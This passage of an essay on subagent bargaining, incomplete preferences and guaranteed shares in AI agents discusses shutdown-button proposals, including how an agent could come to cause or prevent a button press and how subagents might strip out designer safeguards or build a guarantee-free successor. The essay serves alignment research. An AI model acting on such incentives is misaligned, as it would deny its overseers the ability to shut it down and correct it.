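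Wentworth and Lorell fix this by randomizing. When the committee members sign, David draws lots, with a one-in-three chance of giving up his veto. The committee can then expect 10 swaps of each kind. On average, it eats anchovy as often as before, mushroom 10 fewer times and pepperoni 10 more times, and each member gains 10.

The same method works whenever a committee prefers one option to another and has no preference between either of them and some third option. A suitable contract moves probability from the worse option to the better one without changing the probability of the third. If no such trio exists, a utility function describes the committee's choices. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that subagents will keep signing contracts until the whole agent maximizes a utility function. They add that a third party could earn a share of the gains by arranging the contracts. They ask economists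 who deny that markets behave like a single maximizer why they haven't become rich this way.

This third party would deserve the fee, unlike the cake broker, because John and David agree about which offers to expect and the contract makes both better off under that shared belief. Alice and Bob share no belief under which both would want the colour rule.

Wentworth and Lorell say their argument doesn't cover subagents with different beliefs. Suppose John expects 30 chances to go from mushroom to anchovy and 10 to go from anchovy to pepperoni, while David expects 10 and 30. Each expects to make most of the sacrifices. If John gives up his veto with probability $p$ and David with probability $q$, John wants the contract only if $20q>30p$ and David only if $20p>30q$. No pair of probabilities satisfies both conditions.

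They suggest that bets or insurance might fix the argument. John could promise to compensate David if offers of pepperoni turn out to be common, which John thinks unlikely, and David could make the opposite promise. Both might then sign. But this fix uses the kind of bet that guaranteed shares are meant to prevent, so it leads back to Critch's theorem and can't show that subagents with different beliefs would give up their guarantees for a reason other than betting.

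One reader pointed out that contracts can also fail because they cost something to draw up, or because the parties have private information. Economists have proved that rational traders with private information sometimes miss deals that would benefit them both.

### Avoiding losses without a contract

Wentworth and Lorell wrote their essay because some researchers hoped to use gaps in a machine's preferences to make it safer. In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proves three theorems showing that, under conditions that look innocuous, a machine with a shutdown button will often try to cause or prevent the pressing of the button, even when it has to give something up to do so. Thornley proposed to avoid this with a machine that has no preference between some options. If such a machine had reason to fill in its missing preferences, the proposal would fail.

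In the discussion of the pizza essay, Thornley replied that the committee loses out only because its members veto each swap without looking ahead. He suggested another rule, which he called Caprice, under which the agent must not make a sequence of trades if another available sequence would be at least as good on all its utility functions and better on at least one. The agent may choose any other sequence.

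Suppose John and David have a mushroom pizza and know that they can swap it for anchovy and then swap the anchovy for pepperoni. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, so Caprice rules out keeping the mushroom. They may stop at anchovy or go on to pepperoni. They avoid the loss without a contract, and they still have no utility function. However, Caprice protects John less than his veto did, because he may end up with anchovy, which he likes less than mushroom.

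Thornley also argues against the view that losses will push an agent to complete its preferences. An agent that looks ahead can avoid the losses by following Caprice, and one that doesn't look ahead never notices them, so neither has a reason to change. A designer or training process that takes future losses into account can still push a short-sighted agent to complete its preferences. Thornley accepts this but replies that human designers can choose to leave the preferences incomplete.

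Wentworth answered that an agent can look ahead without knowing which trades it will be able to make. When John and David decide whether to take the anchovy, they may not know if anyone will later offer them pepperoni. He thought Caprice worked mainly because small decision trees leave out this uncertainty.

Thornley responded that the agent can treat the uncertain future as a lottery. Suppose there is a 50% chance that pepperoni will be offered later, and the committee would accept it. Swapping mushroom for anchovy is then worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 1 = 2 to John, the same as keeping mushroom, and ½ × 2 + ½ × 3 = 2.5 to David, who values mushroom at 1. Caprice therefore requires the swap. If the chance of pepperoni were 40%, the swap would be worth only 1.8 to John, and the rule would allow either choice.

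Sami Petersen turned this defence into theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He calls an agent unexploitable if its preferences never force it into a sure loss, and opportunistic if it never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Under his rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, the agent chooses from the plans it now finds acceptable one that no other such plan would have beaten at an earlier point. He proves that an agent that plans backwards from its final choices and follows this rule is both unexploitable and opportunistic, even under uncertainty.

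Petersen also asks whether the rule would gradually fill in the agent's preferences. He compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that can't rank a bale of hay against a bucket of water. Once it starts walking, we can predict which it will reach, but it had no preference between them when it set off. He also considers an agent that discovers choices it had never imagined. If those choices lead only to outcomes it already knew about, its preferences stay as incomplete as before. New outcomes can settle some of its open choices, but he proves a limit on how many.

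Wentworth objected that for a machine with a shutdown button, we care what it does, not which other plans it might have chosen at the start. If it arbitrarily picks a plan in which someone presses the button and sticks to that plan, it will act as though it had always wanted the button pressed. The policy polygon supports his objection because, if the agent can mix its plans, any Pareto optimal plan maximizes some weighted sum.

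Neither defence protects Bob. In Petersen's proofs, the agent has a single set of probabilities, so its subagents differ only in what they want. If Alice and Bob each judge by their own beliefs, Caprice forbids the even rule, because each expects 27 from the colour rule and only 20 from the even rule. Caprice allows the even rule only if we judge both their prospects by a shared forecast. With the chance of red at one half, the colour rule is worth 15 to each of them, and Caprice forbids the colour rule instead.

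### Gambles that everyone assesses alike

Guaranteed shares can also block gambles that have nothing to do with conflicting forecasts. In the coin-toss example based on Gustafsson's work, maximizing the product after the toss lowered what both Alice and Bob expected. His general proof applies a function $f$ to each person's expectation and adds up the results. The function always rises, but each extra unit of well-being counts for less than the one before. There must therefore be positive numbers $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ for which

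$$f(1)-f(1-\delta)>f(1+\delta+\varepsilon)-f(1)$$

In words, taking $\delta$ from one person matters more than giving a slightly larger amount to another.

Suppose the equal option gives Alice and Bob 1 each. On heads, the unequal option gives Alice $1+\delta+\varepsilon$ and Bob $1-\delta$, and on tails it swaps these amounts. By the inequality, the agent chooses the equal option on both heads and tails, although Alice and Bob would each have expected $1+\varepsilon/2$ from always choosing the unequal option.

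Taking $f$ to be the logarithm extends the proof to Nash products. If an agent bargains afresh after each event, with equal bargaining power and a disagreement point fixed at zero, it will refuse the unequal option whenever $\varepsilon<\delta^2/(1-\delta)$. With $\delta=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=8$, the unequal option gives one subagent 9.9 and the other 0.1. The product is 0.99, just below 1, so the agent gives each subagent 1 when each could have expected 5. As $\delta$ approaches 1, the expected loss can be arbitrarily large. Guaranteeing each subagent at least 1 after every toss would have the same effect.

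A broker could charge Alice and Bob 3 each to arrange the gamble and still double what each of them expects to get. This is a better argument against rigid shares than the colour rule, because Alice and Bob both know that the coin is fair.

Gustafsson argues that only the agent's own rule for choosing prevents it from following the better plan, and that rule is what we are trying to assess. This is his reply to the objection that the plan was never available because the agent could foresee that it would choose equality after the toss.

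An agent can avoid the loss by committing to a plan before the toss. But if the coin then lands heads, the agent knowingly gives Alice 9.9 and Bob 0.1 when it could have given them 1 each. Gustafsson objects that this abandons the idea of putting the worse off first, and someone who wanted to guarantee Bob a share could make the same objection.

Alice and Bob could instead write a guarantee that blocks only the bets they disagree about, by requiring each person's expected share to meet some minimum under both Alice's beliefs and Bob's. The coin toss would pass with a minimum of 1, because each person's expected share is 5 under either set of beliefs. With the cake, any minimum above 3 would block the colour rule, because Bob's expected share is only 3 under Alice's beliefs. This guarantee would protect Bob's share from his own bad forecasts but not from bad luck.

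### The vote to abolish the guarantee

The critic's argument also works without a broker. Suppose the subagents could vote on whether to keep their guarantees before the agent had observed anything. In the cake example, every reduction in the guarantees raises what both Alice and Bob expect to get, so they would vote to remove them.

If a guarantee rules out every ex ante Pareto optimal policy, then for any policy it allows, the subagents can find another that at least one of them prefers and none opposes. No subagent would then defend the guarantee when they set up the agent.

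Bob will want it back after a red reading, but only for the cake he has just lost. If he still thinks the next reading will be green, he will vote to leave the next cake unprotected. This argument applies especially to an updateless agent, because it treats the choice it would have made before seeing the evidence as binding.

One answer is that the vote is spurious, because Alice and Bob want the change for reasons that can't both be right. But someone needs the authority to discount their votes. If Alice and Bob own the robot, a manufacturer who refused to remove the floor would be overruling two adults on what to do with their own cake. There is no one else to refuse if they are the only parts of a single mind.

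The answer is more convincing when the subagents are hypotheses about what people value. A puppy hypothesis can't consent to a bet. Designers can calculate that it would accept one in their model, but the people who may turn out to love puppies haven't agreed to it. The designers have a reason to protect those people's interests regardless of how the hypotheses would vote in the model.

Another answer is to make the shares non-transferable, as democracies do with votes, which citizens may not sell. A machine's designers could likewise give its subagents no way to transfer influence. The designers would have to block several routes, since Wentworth and Lorell expect subagents to use contracts, binding commitments and changes to the agent itself. The agent could also build a successor without the guarantee.

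Even then, every subagent would want to remove the guarantee, and a capable agent might find a way to do so that its designers had missed. It would be safer if the subagents didn't want to remove it. If Alice and Bob voted according to a pooled forecast that put the chance of red at one half, both would prefer the even rule and vote to keep the guarantee. So a guarantee is most secure when subagents share their beliefs but keep their own values.

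### A machine whose subagents must never agree

Pooling beliefs would ruin one of Wentworth and Lorell's own designs. *A Shutdown Problem Proposal* describes an AI that acts twice, and people may press a shutdown button between the two actions. One subagent wants the AI to carry out its task, and the other wants it to shut down. Unless both approve an action, the AI takes a harmless default action.

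The task subagent acts as though the button will certainly stay unpressed, and the shutdown subagent acts as though it will certainly be pressed. Both act as though nothing can affect this. They therefore bet all their influence on the button. The task subagent agrees to hand over complete control if the button is pressed, which it treats as impossible, and the shutdown subagent agrees to do the same if it stays unpressed. Once the outcome is known, one of them controls the AI completely.

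Until then, each subagent's veto guarantees it at least what it would expect from the default action. For example, the shutdown subagent would block the creation of a successor that resisted being switched off. Neither subagent thinks it can affect the button, so neither should try to, though Wentworth and Lorell are less confident of this than of their other claims.

*Nash Bargaining between Subagents doesn't solve the Shutdown Problem* shows why the opposite assumptions matter. Its agent multiplies the two subagents' utilities and maximizes the expected product, using a single realistic probability that someone will press the button. If the product is 0.3 when someone presses it and 0.6 when nobody does, and the chances are even, the agent expects 0.45. If it could cut the chance of a press to 10% by giving up 0.05 of the product, it would expect 0.52, so it would interfere. If the two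 values were reversed, it would try to get someone to press the button. Unless the values are equal, it has a reason to interfere. Nash's own formula takes each subagent's expectation before multiplying, but both expectations would still depend on the chance of a press, so the agent would generally still have a reason to interfere.

Wentworth and Lorell's design avoids the temptation by having the subagents act on false beliefs, and one reader pointed out that an outsider could win money from them. Suppose both subagents think there is an even chance that a person will push the button, but neither thinks the push will affect the button's state. The outsider sells them a 40-cent ticket that pays $1 if the person's action and the button's state don't match. The task subagent expects the button to stay unpressed, so it thinks the ticket will win if the person pushes, while the shutdown subagent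 thinks it will win if the person doesn't. Because they share the mistake, both value the ticket at 50 cents and neither vetoes the purchase. As long as the button works, they lose 40 cents every time.

The reader didn't consider this fatal, since a machine that people can switch off will probably be inefficient in some ways. In reply, someone suggested adding a third subagent that has accurate beliefs and cares only about making money from the bets inside the AI. This subagent would correct the AI's odds, so outsiders could no longer profit from them. But the person who suggested it had no argument either way about whether the AI would then start trying to influence its button.

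## What guaranteed shares cost in competition, and what they buy

An agent that no broker can exploit may still end up poorer than a rival that learns faster. If it guarantees a bad forecaster some influence over its bets, it will keep betting worse than a rival that has stopped listening to that forecaster. The rival's wealth grows faster, and in the long run it owns nearly everything. Economists call a version of this argument the market selection hypothesis. *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?* (Blume and Easley, 2006) showed that, all else equal, complete markets (those where people can bet on every possible event) favour traders who update by Bayes' rule and whose priors include the truth. If the same holds for AI systems, competition should favour agents with a single mixture prior over agents with guaranteed shares.

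### The price of listening to a bad forecaster

Suppose the robot now makes its money by betting on the tint. Alice still puts the chance of red at 90%, Bob still puts it at 10%, and the true chance is 90%. Before each reading, the robot pools their forecasts and divides all its wealth between red and green in proportion to the pooled probabilities.

Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025), in *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*, give a formula for what a bad forecast costs such a bettor. If $q_s$ is the true chance of outcome $s$ and $\alpha_s$ is the fraction of wealth staked on it, the bettor's wealth falls behind that of someone who stakes the true chances by an average of

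$$\sum_s q_s\ln\frac{q_s}{\alpha_s}$$

per bet. Ticket prices don't appear in the formula because both bettors pay the same ones. The unit is the nat, and falling behind by one nat means having $1/e$, or about 37%, of the other bettor's wealth.

If Alice and Bob have fixed equal shares, the pooled chance of red is always 50%, and the cost per bet is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.5}\approx 0.529-0.161=0.368$$

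After 100 bets, the robot has about one part in $10^{16}$ of the wealth it would have if it had listened only to Alice, a gap of 36.8 nats in log wealth.

If Alice has 90% of the influence and Bob has 10%, the pooled chance of red is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82%. The cost falls to

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.82}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.18}\approx 0.084-0.059=0.025$$

Over 100 bets this comes to 2.5 nats, which leaves the robot with about a twelfth of the wealth that Alice's forecasts alone would have earned.

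With Bayesian weights, the robot ends up with as much money as if Alice and Bob had each managed half of it. Alice's half alone would grow to half of what she could have made with all the money, so the robot's log wealth is at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats, lower than if Alice had managed everything. This limit holds over any number of bets, in line with Beygelzimer and colleagues' bound for betting markets.

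The figure of 0.025 assumes that the weights stay at 90% and 10%. If Bob's 10% is a floor and the weights follow Bayes' rule above it, the robot does worse, because it overreacts to Alice's occasional misses. A single green reading divides her odds by nine and takes the weights from 90:10 to 50:50, which raises the loss on the next bet to 0.368 nats. Over a long run, Alice has 90% of the weight for 81 of every 91 bets, 50% for nine and 10% for one, so the average loss is 0.072 nats per bet.

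| How the robot weights the forecasts | Average cost | Wealth after 100 bets, compared with following Alice |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50:50 | 0.368 per bet | One part in $10^{16}$ |
| Fixed at 90:10 | 0.025 per bet | About 1/12 |
| Bayes' rule with a 10% floor | 0.072 per bet | About 1/1,400 |
| Bayes' rule with no floor | At most 0.69 in total | At least 1/2 |

Even a small cost, if it recurs with every bet, eventually wipes out an agent's share of the market. Easley and colleagues measure a learner's regret, which is how far its growth falls short of what the best fixed division of stakes in hindsight would have achieved. They prove that an agent keeps a lasting share of the market only if its regret stays within a constant of every rival's. A learner whose regret grows only logarithmically with the number of bets still loses everything to a Bayesian that started with a finite list of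 hypotheses including the true one.

### When the best forecaster changes

Now suppose that after 100 bets the true chance of red drops to 10%, so that Bob's forecasts become the accurate ones.

Each red reading multiplies Alice's odds by nine, and each green one divides them by nine. After about 90 reds and 10 greens, a robot with Bayesian weights favors Alice over Bob by $9^{80}$ to 1. Once the readings favor Bob, her odds fall as fast as they rose, so he needs about 100 more bets to catch up. Until then, the robot bets almost entirely on Alice's forecasts. It falls behind someone who follows Bob by 0.8 × ln 9 ≈ 1.76 nats per bet, or about 176 nats in all.

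With a 10% floor, Bob draws level after one green reading and has 90% of the weight after two.

| How the robot weights the forecasts | Nats lost over 200 bets, compared with following Alice and then Bob |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 50:50 | 74 |
| Fixed at 90:10 | 126 |
| Bayes' rule with no floor | 176 |
| Bayes' rule with a 10% floor | 16 |

Even a robot that never learns anything and keeps the weights equal now finishes far ahead of the Bayesian one.

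Herbster and Warmuth (1998) compared an algorithm with the best way, in hindsight, to divide a sequence into segments and follow a different expert in each (*Tracking the Best Expert*). With $n$ experts, $\ell$ rounds and $k$ changes of expert, they bounded the algorithm's extra loss by a multiple of $k\log n+k\log(\ell/k)$, so for a fixed $k$ the bound grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

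Their algorithm, fixed share, updates the experts' weights after each round and then makes every expert give a small fraction of its weight to the others. In spite of the name, the experts' shares are not fixed. Koolen and de Rooij (2013), in *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies*, describe a version with $K$ experts in which each new weight is

$$w_i'=(1-\alpha)\,w_i^{\text{Bayes}}+\frac{\alpha}{K}$$

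When $\alpha$ is 0, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. When $\alpha$ is 1, the weights are always equal and the algorithm forgets everything it has learned about who predicts well. For the robot's 200 bets, with one change of forecaster and $\alpha=1/199$, their bound on the cost is

$$2\ln 2+\ln 199+198\ln\frac{199}{198}\approx 7.7$$

nats, about half the cost of the 10% floor. At this setting, Bob's weight can never fall below a quarter of one percent. That is enough, because each green reading multiplies his odds by about nine, and three in a row give him a majority. A reserve one-fortieth the size delays his recovery by only a bet or so.

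To choose $\alpha$ well, the designer has to guess how often the best forecaster will change. *Efficient tracking of a growing number of experts* (2017) avoids the guess by letting the rate fall as $1/t$ after $t$ rounds. Its bound for the robot's 200 bets is 11.3 nats, compared with 7.7 for the well-chosen rate. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) extends the idea to infinitely many forecasters.

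Easley and colleagues shrink the reserve even faster, by adding $1/t^2$ to each weight after round $t$ and then rescaling. If the true chances never change, the total cost very probably stays below a constant, as it does for an ordinary Bayesian. If the chances change a few times, the cost grows only with the logarithm of the number of bets. By the hundredth bet, Bob's reserve is about one ten-thousandth, and he needs roughly five green readings to regain a majority.

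### A floor without a bargain

None of these algorithms requires the experts to bargain. If Alice and Bob used Nash bargaining to choose a complete betting policy, with the robot's long-run growth as their shared aim, the result would be ex ante Pareto optimal. By Critch's theorem, the robot would then use Bayesian weights with no floor, and it would take 100 bets to notice that Bob was right.

The subagents could instead bargain before each bet, with tickets on either colour costing 50 cents and no bet as the disagreement point. Any uneven stake that one of them liked would look like a losing bet to the other, so the robot would never bet. That has the same result as staking half its wealth on each colour, and it forgoes 0.368 nats each time. Neither bargain produces the useful combination of a small guaranteed minimum share with ordinary learning above it.

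An agent can have such a floor and still use a single prior. Koolen and de Rooij show that fixed share is Bayesian updating with a prior over sequences of experts. One hypothesis in that prior is that Alice will predict best for the first 100 bets and Bob after that. An expected-utility maximizer that allowed for such changes from the start would adapt just as quickly. Another version, which *Adaptive and Efficient Algorithms for Tracking the Best Expert* (2019) calls projection update, has an exact floor. It moves the weights to the nearest point at which every expert has at least the minimum. This approach goes back to Herbster and Warmuth's *Tracking the Best Linear Predictor* (2001).

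A reserve that helps the robot recover from a change is much too small to get Bob any cake, because for that he needs more than a third of the influence over who eats. If he also had a fixed third of the influence over forecasts, each bet while Alice was right would reduce the robot's log wealth by 0.186 nats relative to betting on her forecasts alone. After 100 such bets, the robot would have less than a hundred-millionth of the wealth that her forecasts alone would have earned.

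### When every forecaster is wrong

Listening to a poor forecaster can also help if its errors offset someone else's. If the true chance of red is 70%, for example, Alice's estimate is too high and Bob's is too low.

| How the robot weights the forecasts | Pooled chance of red | Nats lost per bet |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 50:50 | 50% | 0.082 |
| Fixed at 75:25 | 70% | 0 |
| Fixed at 90:10 | 82% | 0.042 |
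| Bayes' rule, in the long run | 90% | 0.154 |

Because Alice is closer to the truth than Bob, Bayesian updating eventually gives her almost all the weight, and the robot does worse than if it had fixed Bob's weight at 10%. *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies* raises the same problem for markets. A market that selects the most accurate trader loses the accuracy it could have gained from traders whose opposite biases cancel out.

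A Bayesian can fix this by adding the missing hypothesis, in this case a third forecaster who says 70%, but only if it thinks of it. Easley and colleagues prove that a Bayesian whose hypotheses don't include the truth eventually loses everything to any rival whose average regret per bet shrinks towards zero. This can take a long time. In one of their simulations, the true chance was 70% and the Bayesian's closest hypothesis was 80%. Its rival had the right hypothesis but learned more slowly. The rival took almost all the wealth over a million rounds, but the Bayesian held at least half of it for about half of the first 10,000 rounds.

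### Does influence compound?

These costs are so large because the robot reinvests everything it wins. If it staked only one dollar each time, with tickets at 50 cents and a 90% chance of red, it would earn an average of 64 cents per bet by following Alice and 51 cents with fixed weights of 90:10. After 100 bets, the robot with the guaranteed share would have made $51 on average, compared with its rival's $64. When winnings compound, the same difference in forecasts leaves the robot with the guaranteed share with a twelfth of its rival's wealth.

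Easley and colleagues make the same distinction. Their results require agents to invest repeatedly and to have more to invest after doing well. When payoffs simply add up, as economists often assume in models of auctions and online retail, slower learners can survive and keep earning. An AI company that spends its profits on training better models is closer to the compounding case. A household robot that shares out one cake a day is closer to the additive case, so rivals will not drive it out for dividing the cake evenly.

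Blume and Easley found that traders' survival in a complete market depends on their discount factors, which measure patience, as well as on their beliefs. Patient traders spend less, which can outweigh worse forecasts. Suppose the robot with fixed weights of 90:10 spends 2% of its wealth between bets and its better-informed rival spends 5%. Spending less adds ln(0.98/0.95) ≈ 0.031 nats per bet to the robot's growth rate relative to its rival's. That is more than the 0.025 the robot loses by listening to Bob, so its wealth grows faster. Blume and Easley also found that in incomplete markets, where traders can't bet on everything, selection may not favour accurate beliefs.

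### Betting on one forecast and sharing the winnings

The robot can avoid most of the cost by giving Bob a fixed share of the winnings without giving him a fixed weight in the forecasts. Suppose it starts with $100, pays 50 cents for each ticket, and sees nine reds and one green. If Alice and Bob each manage $50 and bet their own beliefs, Alice ends up with about $1,984 and Bob with less than a cent. A robot that pools their forecasts with Bayesian weights and bets for both also ends up with about $1,984, and it can give them about $992 each.

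The money grows equally fast under both arrangements, and only its ownership differs. So a guaranteed share of the proceeds need not make an agent less competitive. The robot again weights beliefs separately from values, as it did when it cut both cakes in half while trusting Alice's forecasts.

It works only if the winnings are something both owners can use, such as money or energy, and Bob has no veto over the bets. He would block staking 90% of the robot's wealth on red if he could, because by his own forecast it loses an average of 1.39 nats each time. And if his aims require spending now while Alice's can wait, his guaranteed share will slow the robot's growth. Spending 2% of its wealth on him after every bet would leave it with 13% of what it would otherwise have after 100 bets, even if its forecasts were perfect.

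### Copying a rival's bets

An agent that can't settle its internal disagreements might do what its rivals do. The essay *Pursuing convergent instrumental subgoals on the user's behalf* describes a scenario in which the sun will turn either green or blue in ten years. People disagree about which because they have different priors, so some buy solar panels that absorb green light and others buy ones that absorb blue. If 60% of the panels people buy absorb green light, an AI acting for an undecided user can spend 60% of the user's budget on those and 40% on the others. The user then produces the same percentage of the world's energy whichever color the sun turns.

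The growth formula gives the same result. If two bettors always stake the same fractions of their wealth on each outcome, the ratio between their fortunes never changes. So the robot could keep up with a rival by copying its 90:10 stakes, while Alice and Bob still disagreed about the tint and shared the proceeds equally.

In the discussion of the essay, one reader asked what would happen if a rival AI was convinced that some famous class of hard problems had a fast solution and poured its resources into looking for one. A copier would waste the same proportion of its resources, but it wouldn't fall behind the rival. The reader also described a way to exploit a copier. A rival could adopt a strange belief that implied it would win a future war, wait for the copier to adopt it too, and then demand a favourable deal. The essay's defenders replied that the copier should use the belief its rival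 started with, though they weren't sure how to identify that belief once the rival had begun to hide it.

One reply suggested that a copier facing several rivals should average their beliefs, weighting each rival by its current influence and updating the weights as influence changes. This is how a market of Kelly bettors sets its price. The copier's outside bets would then follow a mixture prior after all, but none of its subagents would have to believe that prior, and none would lose its share of the proceeds.

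Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) turned the idea into a general premise for arguments about AI safety. The premise is that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the long-run future, a similarly sized group of humans has an analogous strategy that captures a similar amount of flexible influence. Wei Dai objected that people may be unable to understand a subtle strategy well enough to copy it, and that an AI that respects its users' mistakes will do worse than one that doesn't. Christiano replied that users wouldn't have to direct each step. They could ask their AI to acquire flexible resources and leave them in control, and it would use everything a comparable unaligned AI knew about which resources were useful. The robot could copy a 90:10 stake in a ticket this way, but it would find it harder to copy a plan it couldn't see until the plan had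 succeeded.

### Should poor performers lose bargaining power?

Richard Ngo, who co-wrote the paper that modelled neural networks as pools of subagents, has described a person's ways of understanding the world as subagents. One subagent might reason about AI from first principles and reach a very strong conclusion. Ngo thinks the others shouldn't simply defer to it, just as a roomful of people shouldn't make their most confident expert a dictator. An economics subagent might stay sceptical until the argument fits what it knows, or until the first subagent makes predictions that come true.

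A reader replied that this needs a rule for weighting the subagents, since otherwise anyone could sway the result by inventing new disciplines and perspectives. The reader suggested an intermediate arrangement in which subagents bargain, but those that perform poorly soon lose bargaining resources and so count for less in later decisions. Public predictions need not be the only test of performance.

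The worry about new perspectives is serious if each one is guaranteed a minimum weight. Suppose four more subagents join the robot, all agree with Bob, and Bob and the newcomers each have a floor of 10%. Alice can then have at most half the weight, and even with that much, the robot loses 0.368 nats per bet instead of 0.025. Without floors, the robot would lose at most ln 6, or 1.8 nats, in total if it gave all six subagents equal starting weights and used Bayesian updating.

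Fixed share limits the problem by dividing one reserve among all subagents, so each one's minimum shrinks as others join. This is a reasonable compromise for forecasts, because a good predictor can recover from even a tiny minimum. It would protect Bob's share of the cake poorly, because anyone could dilute it by adding claimants.

### Ngo's case for coalitional agency

In 2025 Ngo went further and argued that we should understand agents as coalitions of cooperating subagents, not as single systems with one set of beliefs and one goal. His main reason is that agents in difficult domains have to invent new concepts, and forcing all their concepts into one framework has significant drawbacks. Suppose a planning subagent comes up with a clever, convoluted plan. Another subagent may have learned from experience that such plans fail, even if it can't criticize the plan in the planner's terms.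 Ngo wants the agent to be able to use that objection. He compares merging frameworks to merging political factions, where the merged faction tends to ignore things that one of the original factions cared about.

On his account, the division into subagents stops at parts whose tasks are so simple that they hardly need new concepts. One such part might exist only to pick up a cup within the next second, and a utility function could describe it well enough.

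A critic answered that useful agents without subagents already exist, such as basic chess engines that search through possible moves and score the results with a fixed formula. Evolution and machine learning select whatever pursues goals well, so the critic expected the members of a successful coalition to turn into parts of a single machine. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small organisms with separate jobs, but they work together so well that people mistake the colony for a jellyfish. The critic also thought a coalition held together by Nash bargaining would be unstable, because its members could choose a leader at random, turning the coalition into an ordinary expected-utility maximizer.

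Ngo replied that choosing a leader at random is far from Pareto optimal, but this depends on how much the subagents can gain by compromising. Cutting the cake is worth 20 to each owner, compared with 15 for a coin toss for control. Alice and Bob couldn't divide the hat they both wanted, so choosing at random isn't far from Pareto optimal in their case. Ngo conceded that coalitions can collapse, as countries fall into dictatorship, but he thought that dictatorships tend to lose out to other countries. Another reader doubted that they would still lose out once AI could do most human work.

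Ngo accepts that coalitions and ideal single agents would behave alike in the limit. He gives the chess program Stockfish as an example of a system near that limit, because it calculates so many lines of play that it can safely ignore ordinary chess wisdom. He expects agents to need coalitions until they can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish plans in chess, and he would call them superintelligent well before then. But he has no theory yet of what structure a coalition's members would agree on, so his argument doesn't show that they would guarantee one another fixed shares.

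The critic later came to agree with him in part, doubting that an agent inside the world it is trying to predict can ever include the true hypothesis in its prior. If it can't, Bayes' rule is only one of several ways to combine advice, and its guarantee of doing almost as well as the best adviser is less useful because all the advisers are wrong. The critic still favoured the Bayesian approach wherever an agent could come up with a reasonable set of hypotheses that included the truth, and remained unconvinced that coalitions were the right alternative.
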